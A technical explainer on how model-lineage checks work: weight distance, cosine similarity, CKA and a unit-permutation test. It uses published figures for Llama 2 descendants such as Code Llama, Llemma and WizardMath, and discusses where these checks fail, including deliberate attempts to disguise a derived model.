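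Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, such as AdamW, which Meta used for its first LLaMA, according to *LLaMA* (2023). At each step, the training program computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With a learning rate of η, it then changes the weight by:

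change = −η × m / √v

If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, m and √v are both 0.001, so the weight moves by η each step. If the gradient stays at 10, the weight still moves by η, because the size of the gradient cancels out. If the gradient keeps switching between positive and negative, m is close to zero but v is not, so the weight moves by less. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) puts the usual step at about η per weight, with occasional steps of up to about 3η.

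### Adding up the steps

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, and another continues pretraining for 100,000 steps at 0.0003. If every step pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would move by the learning rate times the number of steps. If each step's direction were random, most of the movement would cancel, and the weight would typically move by the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps.

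| | 1,000 steps at 0.00002 | 100,000 steps at 0.0003 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in the same direction | 0.02 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Random directions | 0.0006 | 0.09 | 150 |

Yu and colleagues usually found changes of up to 0.002 after SFT, which is between the two estimates for the short run. They found changes of about 0.03 after continued pretraining, which is a third of the random estimate for the long run and a thousandth of the other estimate. Real training steps therefore largely cancel each other out. Developers also lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so most steps are smaller than they would be at the peak rate.

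Shiromani measured this cancellation in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions. The table shows how far the last part of the main pretraining stage moved the weights, as a percentage of the weight norm (the length of the model's weight vector).

| Number of final steps | Shift (% of weight norm) |
|---|---|
| 814 | 2.7 |
| 10,814 | 7.3 |
| 100,814 | 15.6 |
| 400,814 | 35.6 |
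| 1,000,814 | 91.8 |

The second row covers 13 times as many steps as the first, but the shift is only 2.7 times as large. Random steps would make it 3.6 times as large. The shift is smaller than that probably because when noise in the training data pushes a weight too far, the error rises and later gradients push the weight back. Beyond 400,000 steps, the shift grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because these longer periods include the early part of training, when the learning rate was high.

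The learning rate has a similar effect in Pythia 1.4B, another language model with published intermediate versions. The last 1,000 steps of its training moved the weights by 1.2% of their norm, while 1,000 steps from an earlier point, when the learning rate was higher, moved them by 2.7%.

Shiromani also varied the two settings separately by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with SFT and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The shifts are again percentages of the weight norm.

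| Learning rate | Steps | Shift after SFT | Shift after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 600 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.000005 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.00005 | 600 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.000005 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold moved the weights about five to ten times as far. Taking nearly 17 times as many steps moved them only about three to four times as far, close to the factor of four expected if each step went in a random direction. Brief training at a high learning rate can therefore move the weights further than much longer training at a low rate.

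### The settings behind Code Llama and Llemma

Code Llama was trained at a high learning rate for many steps. Meta started from Llama 2 and trained on another 500 billion tokens in batches of 4 million, or about 125,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate for further training, but *Code Llama* (2023) reports that keeping Llama 2's original rate gave the best results.

Llemma's developers then trained Code Llama further on mathematical text. *Llemma* (2023) reports 42,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 for the 7B model. If the steps went in random directions and the learning rate stayed at its peak, a typical weight would move by about 0.02, in addition to its movement during Code Llama's training. The 34B model had only 12,000 steps with a peak of 0.00005, which gives about 0.005 by the same formula. The 7B model therefore probably moved about four times as far from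 its parent, although both models are called Llemma and started from Code Llama.

Llemma's developers also changed a setting, separate from the weights, that controls how the model represents word positions. The attention matrices may have had to change to work with the new setting.

### Weight decay

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. With a decay setting λ, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ before adding Adam's change. Meta set λ at 0.1 for the first LLaMA.

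Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, that setting would shrink a weight by only 0.2%. Over 100,000 steps at 0.0003, the effect is much larger:

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

If the gradients did nothing to restore it, only about 5% of the original weight would be left, or about 22% if the learning rate averaged half its peak. In practice, gradients keep rebuilding the weights that the model needs, so the model keeps its abilities. But after long training, much of a weight's value may come from recent updates instead of the parent model.

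Weight decay alone multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The final length depends on the balance between decay and Adam's updates. A developer who continues training with a different learning rate or decay setting can therefore produce a descendant whose weight vector is longer or shorter than its parent's.

### Shifts in published models

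Measurements of published models show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues compared several 13-billion-weight models with their parents and reported the range that contains the middle 80% of the weight changes:

| Model | Compared with | Middle 80% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 13B | Llama 2 13B | within ±0.0006 |
| WizardLM 13B | Llama 2 13B | within ±0.0016 |
| WizardCoder-Python 13B | Code Llama Python 13B | within ±0.00018 |
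| WizardCoder-Python 13B | Llama 2 13B | within ±0.038 |

The last two rows both describe WizardCoder-Python. Its weight changes from Llama 2 are about 210 times as large as those from Code Llama Python, the model its developers fine-tuned. A strict threshold would identify it as a derivative of Code Llama Python but not of Llama 2, although it descends from both. An examiner who suspects that a model has a distant ancestor should therefore also compare it with that ancestor's known descendants. A close match with one of them, together with records of that descendant's origin, would establish the whole line of descent.

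*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between fine-tuned and unrelated models. The goal was to save storage space by keeping only the differences between a fine-tuned model and its parent. For three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, these differences were small and formed a narrow bell curve around zero. The differences between Llama 3.1 8B and three models from the Mistral family were much larger and more spread out, even though the designs are almost identical.

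They conclude that weight differences are a simple and robust way to trace a model's origin, and report consistent results for many other models. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but the three Llama examples are fine-tuned models and do not show that the method would work for a model with as much further training as Llemma.

Expressing each shift as a percentage of the weight norm makes models of different sizes easier to compare. All the figures below are Shiromani's.

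| Further training | Shift (% of weight norm) |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, later pretraining after the main stage | 37 |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 15–16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SFT | 12 |
| Five Olmo 3 7B models, reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15 |
| Five models, DPO | 0.04–0.14 |
| Four models, reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.05–0.11 |

The weight vectors of two unrelated models are nearly perpendicular, so if their norms are equal, the distance between them is about 141% of that norm. Every shift in the table is well below that, even for the two Olmo 3 SFT models, which moved about a hundred times as far as the models that had reinforcement learning or DPO.

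The Llama 2 comparison includes larger shifts. If Llama 2's norm is about 86, as estimated earlier, Vicuna's weights moved by about 5% of that norm and Code Llama's by about 108%. The term "continued pretraining" therefore covers shifts at least as different as 37% and 108%, so it is little help in predicting whether a threshold will work.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged

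After reinforcement learning, many of the weights in a published file are identical to those in the parent's file. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training changed as little as 5% of the weights. With a method called PRIME, about 20% of the weights changed consistently, another 8% received updates that cancelled out, and about 70% were never updated.

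Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast with SFT in *The Path Not Taken*, though with less extreme figures. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged.

Rounding explains part of this variation. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 rounds back to the original value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before the stored number changed.

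Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so changes too small to show in the 16-bit version can still add up. Without that copy, these small changes are lost. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without a 32-bit copy, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and 36% to 46% never changed at 0.00005. At the two lower learning rates he tested, keeping a 32-bit copy moved the weights 1.5 to 14 times as far.

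The problem also affects ordinary fine-tuning. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, cites a study of small language models in which 77% to 98% of the weights stored in bfloat16 never changed. Two developers who use the same data, learning rate and number of steps can therefore produce models at different distances from the parent if their software handles rounding differently.

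Researchers disagree about how much rounding explains why reinforcement learning changes so few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* treats this as a property of reinforcement learning itself. But when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change, which suggests that many of them had been receiving updates too small to store.

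But they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning tends to change the same parts of a model each time. They compared five models that different developers had trained from the same parent, using different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

Whatever the cause, unchanged weights are useful evidence of derivation. Two independent models would have the same number in the same position only by coincidence. A rough calculation suggests that this would happen for about one weight in a thousand in bfloat16, if both models' weights follow the same bell curve around zero. A match at 36% of positions, the lowest figure for reinforcement learning in *The Path Not Taken*, would be very hard to explain without a common origin.

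Small weight changes can still noticeably change a model's answers, as they did with FinGPT Forecaster. Shiromani compared how much each model's training changed its predictions with how much random weight changes of the same size did. DPO changed predictions about 400 to 23,000 times as much as random changes did, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The later stages of Olmo 3's pretraining moved the weights hundreds of times as far as DPO did, but changed predictions about as much as random changes of that size.

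### Which matrices move

Parts of a model can also move by very different amounts, which the total distance doesn't show. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions. The original weights had a norm of 1,427, and fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, or 0.44% of that norm.

About half of the squared shift came from the parts of the model that choose the answer, which contain only 6.3% of the weights. A typical weight there moved about four times as far as one elsewhere. This closely matches the difference in learning rate, which Khan and colleagues set four times as high for those parts (0.0001 instead of 0.000025).

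Fine-tuning left 81% of the weights in the embedding table unchanged, compared with 2% in one of the answer-choosing parts. This is probably because the table stores a list of numbers for each token, and the training data, which had fewer than 3,000 examples, did not contain most of those tokens.

The result therefore depends on which matrices the comparison includes. Leaving out Laya's answer-choosing parts would reduce the measured distance from 6.34 to about 4.5. Including a large embedding table that barely changed would lower the average change over all the weights.

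LoRA is a more extreme case because it leaves some matrices unchanged. The others can still change a lot if the learning rate is high or the training is long. This may be why a LoRA model was the most distant of the seven close derivatives in the Llama 2 comparison.

### When a descendant is further away than an unrelated model

Long training can change both the direction of a model's weight vector and its length. The formula used earlier to estimate Llama 2's norm shows how the two changes combine in the L2 distance. It comes from expanding the squared difference for each weight and adding up the results:

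‖a − b‖² = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ² − 2Σaᵢbᵢ

The first two sums are the squared norms, and the last sum, Σaᵢbᵢ, is the product of the two norms and the cosine, so:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos(a, b)

If all the models have the same norm, a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so both measures rank the models in the same order. If the norms differ, the two rankings can disagree. The following invented models show how, using a reference model with a norm of 100:

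| Suspect model | Norm | Cosine with reference | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant, same norm | 100 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Descendant, norm doubled | 200 | 0.9 | 118 |
| Unrelated, small norm | 50 | 0 | 112 |
| Unrelated, same norm | 100 | 0 | 141 |

The descendant with the doubled norm still points in nearly the same direction as the reference, but it is further away than the unrelated model with the small norm. The calculations are:

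Descendant: √(100² + 200² − 2 × 100 × 200 × 0.9) = √14,000 ≈ 118

Unrelated model: √(100² + 50² − 0) = √12,500 ≈ 112

Any threshold high enough to identify this descendant would also misclassify the unrelated model as a derivative. Cosine similarity separates the two easily, since it is 0.9 for the descendant and 0 for the unrelated model.

Rearranging the formula shows how much of the distance comes from the change in length:

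‖a − b‖² = (‖b‖ − ‖a‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos(a, b))

The first term is zero when the norms are equal, and the second is zero when the directions are the same. For the descendant with the doubled norm, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 4,000. Most of its squared distance from the reference therefore comes from the growth of the weights, which doesn't indicate whether the two models are related.

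This example shows that a descendant can be further from its base model than an unrelated model is, while keeping a similar direction. Checking whether this happened to Llemma would require norms or angles, but the published table gives only distances.

The estimate of 86 for Llama 2's norm suggests that Llemma's weights grew. If Llemma's norm were also 86, the two models could be at most 172 apart, even if their weights pointed in opposite directions. The published distance is 189, so Llemma's norm must be at least 103. If the angle between the models is 90 degrees or less, its norm must be at least about 168, nearly twice Llama 2's.

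These figures are rough, because they depend on an inferred norm and on distances that the researchers averaged over layers. They also don't determine how much the direction of the weights changed. Llemma's weights could have a norm of about 168 and a cosine of 0 with Llama 2's, or a norm of about 263 and a cosine of 0.9, and either would give the published distance. Computing the norm and cosine from the published weights would show which is closer to the truth.

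## Cosine similarity after fine-tuning

Several groups have tested cosine similarity instead of raw distance, because a descendant's weights can grow without changing direction much. Ordinary fine-tuned models score far higher than unrelated models. Heavily trained descendants score much lower than ordinary fine-tuned ones, and some pruned descendants score no higher than unrelated models.

### A survey of LLaMA's descendants

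In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues compared the first LLaMA 7B with ten of its descendants and four independent models of the same size. They joined all of each model's weights into one vector and calculated its cosine similarity to LLaMA's vector.

| Model | Cosine with LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.9991 |
| MedAlpaca | 0.9990 |
| WizardLM | 0.9989 |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 0.9987 |
| Koala | 0.9982 |
| Vicuna | 0.9980 |
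| Baize | 0.9973 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.9970 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.9968 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0.9952 |
| *Llama 2 (independent)* | 0.0151 |
| *OpenLLaMA (independent)* | 0.0116 |
| *Baichuan (independent)* | 0.0083 |
| *InternLM (independent)* | 0.0028 |

The descendants were trained in different ways. Most had supervised fine-tuning, some of it with LoRA, but MiniGPT-4's developers extended the model to handle images, and Chinese-LLaMA had continued pretraining in a new language. Even so, the descendant farthest from LLaMA is only 5.6 degrees away, while the closest independent model is 89 degrees away.

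Independent models have a cosine similarity near zero because the products in the cosine formula mostly cancel. If two lists of n weights are random and unrelated, about half the products are positive and half negative, and the cosine is typically within about 1/√n of zero. For seven billion weights, that is about 0.00001. Unlike the raw distance between unrelated models, this value does not depend on the magnitude of the weights.

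The measured scores of 0.0028 to 0.0151 are small but hundreds of times larger than the random estimate. Independently trained models therefore share some structure, so an examiner can't use 1/√n to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence.

Zeng and colleagues argue that a model's direction becomes stable once pretraining has converged. To check this, they trained a 350-million-weight model for 360,000 steps and compared versions saved every 50,000 steps. The direction changed less and less as training went on. But the falling learning rate during pretraining would produce the same pattern, and the direction could start changing again if a developer later raised the rate.

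### Trying to train the similarity away

All ten known descendants had a high cosine, but others might not. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to make a working descendant with a low cosine. They repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning with an extra term in the training objective that penalised similarity to LLaMA's weights, then measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks.

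| Model | Cosine with LLaMA 7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1 | 61.4 |
| Alpaca, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.9991 | 62.5 |
| Alpaca, with penalty | 0.9713 | 40.3 |
| Alpaca, with penalty | 0.8721 | 33.4 |
| Alpaca, with penalty | 0.8023 | 33.2 |
| Alpaca, with penalty | 0.7756 | 33.5 |

Guessing would average about 34% across the benchmarks, since three offer two possible answers and five offer four. The model did no better than that by the time its cosine similarity had fallen to 0.87. Most of the drop in accuracy came earlier. At 0.97, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, had already fallen from 76% to 31%.

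Zeng and colleagues conclude that it is fairly hard to preserve the base model's performance without a high cosine. The experiment supports this only for one crude method of lowering the cosine. Part of each update comes from the penalty's gradient, which depends only on the two lists of weights and not on whether the model still works. A short fine-tuning run has little chance to repair the resulting damage.

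Reordering a layer's hidden units can also change the direction of the weights without harming the model. Zeng and colleagues mention this and build measures that such reordering leaves unchanged. Long training can change the direction too. Code Llama, a useful programming model, has a cosine of about 0.53 with Llama 2, far below the point at which the penalised Alpaca had stopped working.

An experiment by Thakur and Khoury suggests that a better objective lowers the cost of hiding. They trained small networks to reduce their own similarity score, which compares products of weight matrices, while also penalising any change in the network's outputs. The result depended on the strength of that second penalty:

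| Strength of output penalty | Final similarity score | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | Network ruined |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | Error up 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | Error up 1.5% |
| 1 or more | 0.91 or higher | Performance preserved |

An independent network scored 0.084, so the third setting made a copy look unrelated while increasing error by 1.5%. These experiments used small networks and a different measure, so the figures don't transfer to Alpaca. But they show how much such a result can depend on the objective, and *HuRef* tested only one objective.

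### Descendants with lower scores

Later researchers tested cosine similarity on Llama 2 descendants with far more training than Alpaca. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first of these studies, reported that cosine similarity failed on four of six fine-tuned models. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) give very different figures for the same four models.

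| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training (tokens) | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9979 | 0.9979 | 0.9980 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9986 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9965 | 0.9996 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.9390 | 0.9276 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.5301 | 0.5333 |
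| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.5052 | 0.5081 |

The near-zero scores in *REEF* are almost certainly wrong. Xu, Wang and colleagues found a distance of only 2.10 between WizardMath's weights and Llama 2's. If Llama 2's norm is about 86, as estimated earlier, that distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9997, close to the 0.9996 that Tang and colleagues measured. A cosine of 0.025 would require a distance of at least 86.

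The likely cause is that Zhang, Liu and colleagues flattened each model into a single list of weights, whereas Tang and colleagues matched corresponding parameters first. Developers often add tokens to a model's vocabulary, as Chinese-LLaMA-2's did, and each new token adds a row to the embedding table. In a flat list, the added rows shift every weight after them to a later position, so the cosine compares unrelated weights.

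Four weights are enough to show the effect. Take the invented reference model from earlier, with weights 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and a perfect copy with one extra number, 0.3, at the front. Comparing the first four numbers of each list gives:

| Position | Reference | Copy with one extra number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
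| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.02, and dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of 0.07. Without the extra number, the cosine would be 1. An examiner can avoid this error by comparing each named matrix with its counterpart and leaving out the added rows.

The 2026 figures still rule out a threshold near 0.99, because Chinese-LLaMA-2 scores about 0.93 and Code Llama and Llemma score just above 0.5. The amount of training text only roughly predicts the score. WizardMath was trained on 360 times as much text as the finance model but has a higher cosine similarity to Llama 2, perhaps because its developers used a lower learning rate.

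The new cosines also raise doubt about Llemma's published distance of 189. Given Llama 2's norm of 86, Code Llama's distance and cosine imply a norm of about 104 for Code Llama, and the same calculation gives about 218 for Llemma. Llemma's training would therefore have had to double the length of Code Llama's weight vector while barely changing its angle to Llama 2, which ordinary training steps are unlikely to do. If Llemma's norm were also about 104, its distance from Llama 2 would be about 96, less than that of any independent model in the comparison.

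This is a rough inference, but if the distance of 189 is an error, the clearest example of a descendant further away than unrelated models is invalid.

### Pruned descendants

Some pruning hardly affects the cosine. If a developer sets individual weights to zero and leaves the rest alone, the cosine with the original equals the length of the remaining weights divided by the original length:

cos = ‖kept weights‖ / ‖all weights‖

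The smallest weights contribute little to the length of the weight vector. If weights follow a bell curve around zero, removing the half closest to zero still leaves a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured 0.956 to 0.962 for three versions of Llama 2 pruned in roughly this way.

Removing whole units lowers cosine similarity much more, because the remaining units no longer sit in their old positions. The Sheared-LLaMA models are Llama 2 7B cut down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, with 2,048 and 2,560 numbers passing between layers instead of 4,096. Tang and colleagues found cosines of 0.022 to 0.030 for these models. The scores were already that low before the developers retrained the pruned models, so the pruning caused the drop.

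*REEF* and *ATTNDIFF* both list exactly zero for the same models. The two papers' pruning results match to four decimal places for every method they both report, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures instead of repeating the measurements.

In the main experiment by Tang and colleagues, unrelated models had an average cosine similarity of 0.034. Sheared-LLaMA's scores are below that, so any threshold low enough to detect these models would also flag many unrelated ones. Detecting them requires first identifying which of the original model's units remain after pruning.

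### Comparing activations instead

*REEF* avoids the problem of matching weights by comparing activations. The examiner runs both models on the same texts, 200 in most of the experiments, and records one layer's activations at the last token of each text. For each model, the examiner then makes a table with 200 rows and columns showing how similar the activations for each pair of texts are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the averages from both tables, K and L, and calculates the cosine between them:

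CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Both tables have 200 rows whatever the size of the layers, so the models can have different shapes. Reordering a layer's units doesn't change the result, because it leaves the similarity between any two texts the same.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for descendants of Llama 2, including 0.996 for Llemma, and below 0.5 for unrelated models. The Sheared-LLaMA models, which cosine similarity misses completely, scored at least 0.93.

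Tang and colleagues could not reproduce that separation. They compared 14 original models from seven families with 56 candidates. Every pair, related or not, scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 misclassified all the unrelated pairs as related. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a method based on groups of neurons that are active together, also reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models.

Part of the problem is that even random activations can have a high CKA. With n texts and d activations per text, two random sets score roughly d/(d + n). For 200 texts and 8,192 activations this gives 0.976, and Tang and colleagues measured the same value. This happens because each text is far more similar to itself than to any other, so the large numbers on the diagonals of the two tables match even when nothing else does. A corrected formula that excludes the diagonals reduced the score to 0.001.

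Real models remained similar after the correction. Seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46, so training accounted for much of the similarity. Models trained on similar text apparently come to treat the same texts as alike. One Qwen3 base model was more similar to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

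Not all of the evidence is against CKA. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested *REEF* on 69 models, a threshold of 0.5 produced no false accusations and identified 28 of 36 descendants. It is unclear why the same threshold was useless in the other test, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations themselves. Their method classified every pair in the main experiment correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and gave Sheared-LLaMA scores of at least 0.88. Like *REEF*, the method requires running both models.

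CKA can also be high for reasons other than inherited weights. FuseLLM 7B combines Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT through their output probabilities instead of their weights. *REEF* lists all three as FuseLLM's sources and reports CKA scores of 0.9996 for Llama 2, 0.67 for OpenLLaMA and 0.62 for MPT. The weight cosines are 0.9997, 0.02 and zero, respectively. Cosine therefore shows more clearly which model's weights FuseLLM started from.

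### Where a threshold could go

On the *HuRef* survey alone, any threshold between 0.02 and 0.99 would separate derived models from independent ones. Later measurements narrow that range. Llemma lowers the upper end to about 0.505, and some pairs of independent models raise the lower end. Thakur and Khoury report 0.089 for Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

A cosine of 0.158 is still a wide angle, about 81 degrees, but it is ten times the highest score for an independent pair in *HuRef*. The difference may be partly due to which weights the researchers included. Normalisation weights, for example, are mostly positive in every model, so they can raise the score of an unrelated pair.

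For models with matching shapes and correctly aligned weights, any threshold between about 0.16 and 0.50 would separate the related pairs from the unrelated ones in these figures. The usual threshold of 0.5 is at the top of that range, and Llemma's score is less than 0.01 above it. Tang and colleagues chose 0.5 to match earlier work on other measures, not because of where cosine scores fall. With it, they identified 77 of 84 related pairs and flagged none of 588 unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.3 would leave a clear margin on both sides, but choosing it now would rely on hindsight, as choosing a distance cut-off of 100 did.

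The 588 unrelated pairs are also weaker evidence than 588 independent pairs would be, because they come from only seven families, which make 21 distinct pairings. If the true false positive rate were 13%, 21 independent comparisons would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found many more errors. They tested cosine on 36 descendants of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models, and their published precision and recall imply these counts:

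| Cosine threshold | Descendants identified (of 36) | Unrelated models wrongly accused (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 4 |

Four unrelated models reportedly have cosines of at least 0.90, far higher than anything in the other surveys. This would be alarming if the figures were reliable, but there is some reason to doubt them. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 loses only one descendant, even though the same paper gives both Code Llama and Llemma scores in that range. The group may have calculated the cosine differently in the two experiments, or mishandled models whose matrices have different shapes.

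Small choices about alignment and which matrices to include can therefore matter more than the choice between 0.3 and 0.5. An examiner who takes a threshold from one paper but calculates the cosine differently won't know how often the threshold will give the wrong answer. Where enough independent models exist, it is safer to score them with the same code and set the threshold from those scores, as Thakur and Khoury do with their own measure.

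## A permutation test that supplies the missing baseline

A raw distance or cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what values independent models would give. Training independent models for comparison costs too much, and few published ones have the right design. Zhu and colleagues instead get their comparison values from the two models themselves. They shuffle the internal units of one model many times, which changes its stored weights but not what it computes, and check whether the unshuffled model is closer to the other model than the shuffled copies are. With this baseline, even L2 distance was enough to identify every related pair among 21 language models, including Llama 2 and Llemma.

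### Reordering a network's hidden units

A small network shows why the order of units is arbitrary. It has one input x, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. The output is the sum. If the incoming weights are 2 and −1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 4, the network computes:

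f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 4 × max(0, −x)

The output is 6 for x = 1 and 4 for x = −1. Swapping the two units gives:

f(x) = 4 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, 2x)

This is the same sum in a different order, so the output is the same for every x. But the stored weights have changed from (2, −1, 3, 4) to (−1, 2, 4, 3). The L2 distance between the two lists is 4.47, and their cosine similarity is 0.67.

The same is true of larger layers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for a layer with N hidden units:

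f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the list of incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is a constant that the unit adds, σ is the non-linear function and aⱼ is the list of outgoing weights. A developer can put the units in any order, as long as each unit's w, b and a move together.

Language models like Llama 2 have a slightly more complicated version of this layer. Each hidden unit has a row in each of two incoming matrices, G and U, and a column in an outgoing matrix, D. Reordering the units therefore means reordering the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so the number of possible orders for a single layer has nearly 40,000 digits.

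The 4,096 numbers that pass from one layer to the next can also go in any order, but almost every matrix in the model has to be rearranged to match. For their L2 test, Zhu and colleagues shuffle both these numbers and the hidden units.

### The test step by step

The examiner starts with two models of the same shape and does the following:

1. Calculate the L2 distance between the models in each layer and add up the results.
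2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and calculate its distance from the other model again.
3. Repeat the second step T times, with a new random order each time.
4. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as close to the other model as the original is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k)/(T + 1).

Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles. If the original is closer than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If 40 copies are at least as close, it is 0.41. (Their pseudocode breaks exact ties at random. It would also return 0 instead of 0.01 in the first case, which is probably a slip, because their theorem and their results both have a minimum of 0.01.)

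Suppose fine-tuning changes the small network's weights from (2, −1, 3, 4) to (2.1, −0.9, 3.1, 3.8). The fine-tuned copy is 0.26 from the original and 4.41 from the version with swapped units. This is weak evidence of derivation because two units have only two possible orders, so an independent network would also be closer to the original order about half the time. The test needs many units. With thousands, the original order is very unlikely to be the closest to an independent network by chance.

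The shuffled copies take the place of the control models described earlier, and the same formula gives the minimum p-value. But they take much less compute, because each one requires a new distance calculation instead of a new training run. An examiner can lower the minimum by shuffling more times.

### Why the p-value is exact

A p-value is exact if, among independent pairs of models, it is 0.01 or less 1% of the time, 0.05 or less 5% of the time, and so on. Zhu and colleagues prove that their test gives exact p-values under two assumptions about the model that the examiner shuffles.

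The first assumption is that any set of random starting weights is exactly as likely as the same set with its units reordered. Standard initialization methods satisfy this because they draw every unit's starting weights in the same way.

The other assumption is that training treats all positions alike. If A is the training procedure, θ⁰ the starting weights and π a reordering, then:

π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

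In words, training a model and then reordering its units gives the same result as reordering the starting weights and then training. Adam has this property. If we swap two units at the start, their gradients swap too, and so do the updates Adam calculates from them. The same happens at every later step, so the finished model is the same except that the two units are swapped.

Under these assumptions, every order of the finished model's units was equally likely, and the random start determined which one occurred. If the other model is independent, its weights contain no information about that random start, so they have no tendency to be closer to the actual order than to any other. The original and its 99 shuffled copies are therefore interchangeable. When the examiner ranks all 100 by distance, the original is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 1% chance of coming first.

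This argument does not depend on what data the developers used or how long they trained. Two independent models trained on the same text may both develop a unit that responds to French, for example, but it might be unit 12 in one model and unit 9,000 in the other. Fine-tuning usually keeps such a unit in the same position. The test therefore detects inherited unit positions, which similar training does not reproduce.

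Some training procedures break the second assumption. Zhu and colleagues give the contrived example of a learning rate that depends on a unit's position. A more realistic example is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. If dropout followed a fixed list of which positions to switch off at each step, training would treat positions differently. But if the choice is random, all positions have the same chance of being switched off, and a more general version of the theorem covers this case. Developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

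The proof makes no assumptions about how the other model was trained, so a publisher can shuffle its own model, whose training it knows, and compare it with a stranger's model without having to trust the stranger. But this protects only against false accusations. Someone who fine-tunes the publisher's model and then reorders its units will probably escape the test.

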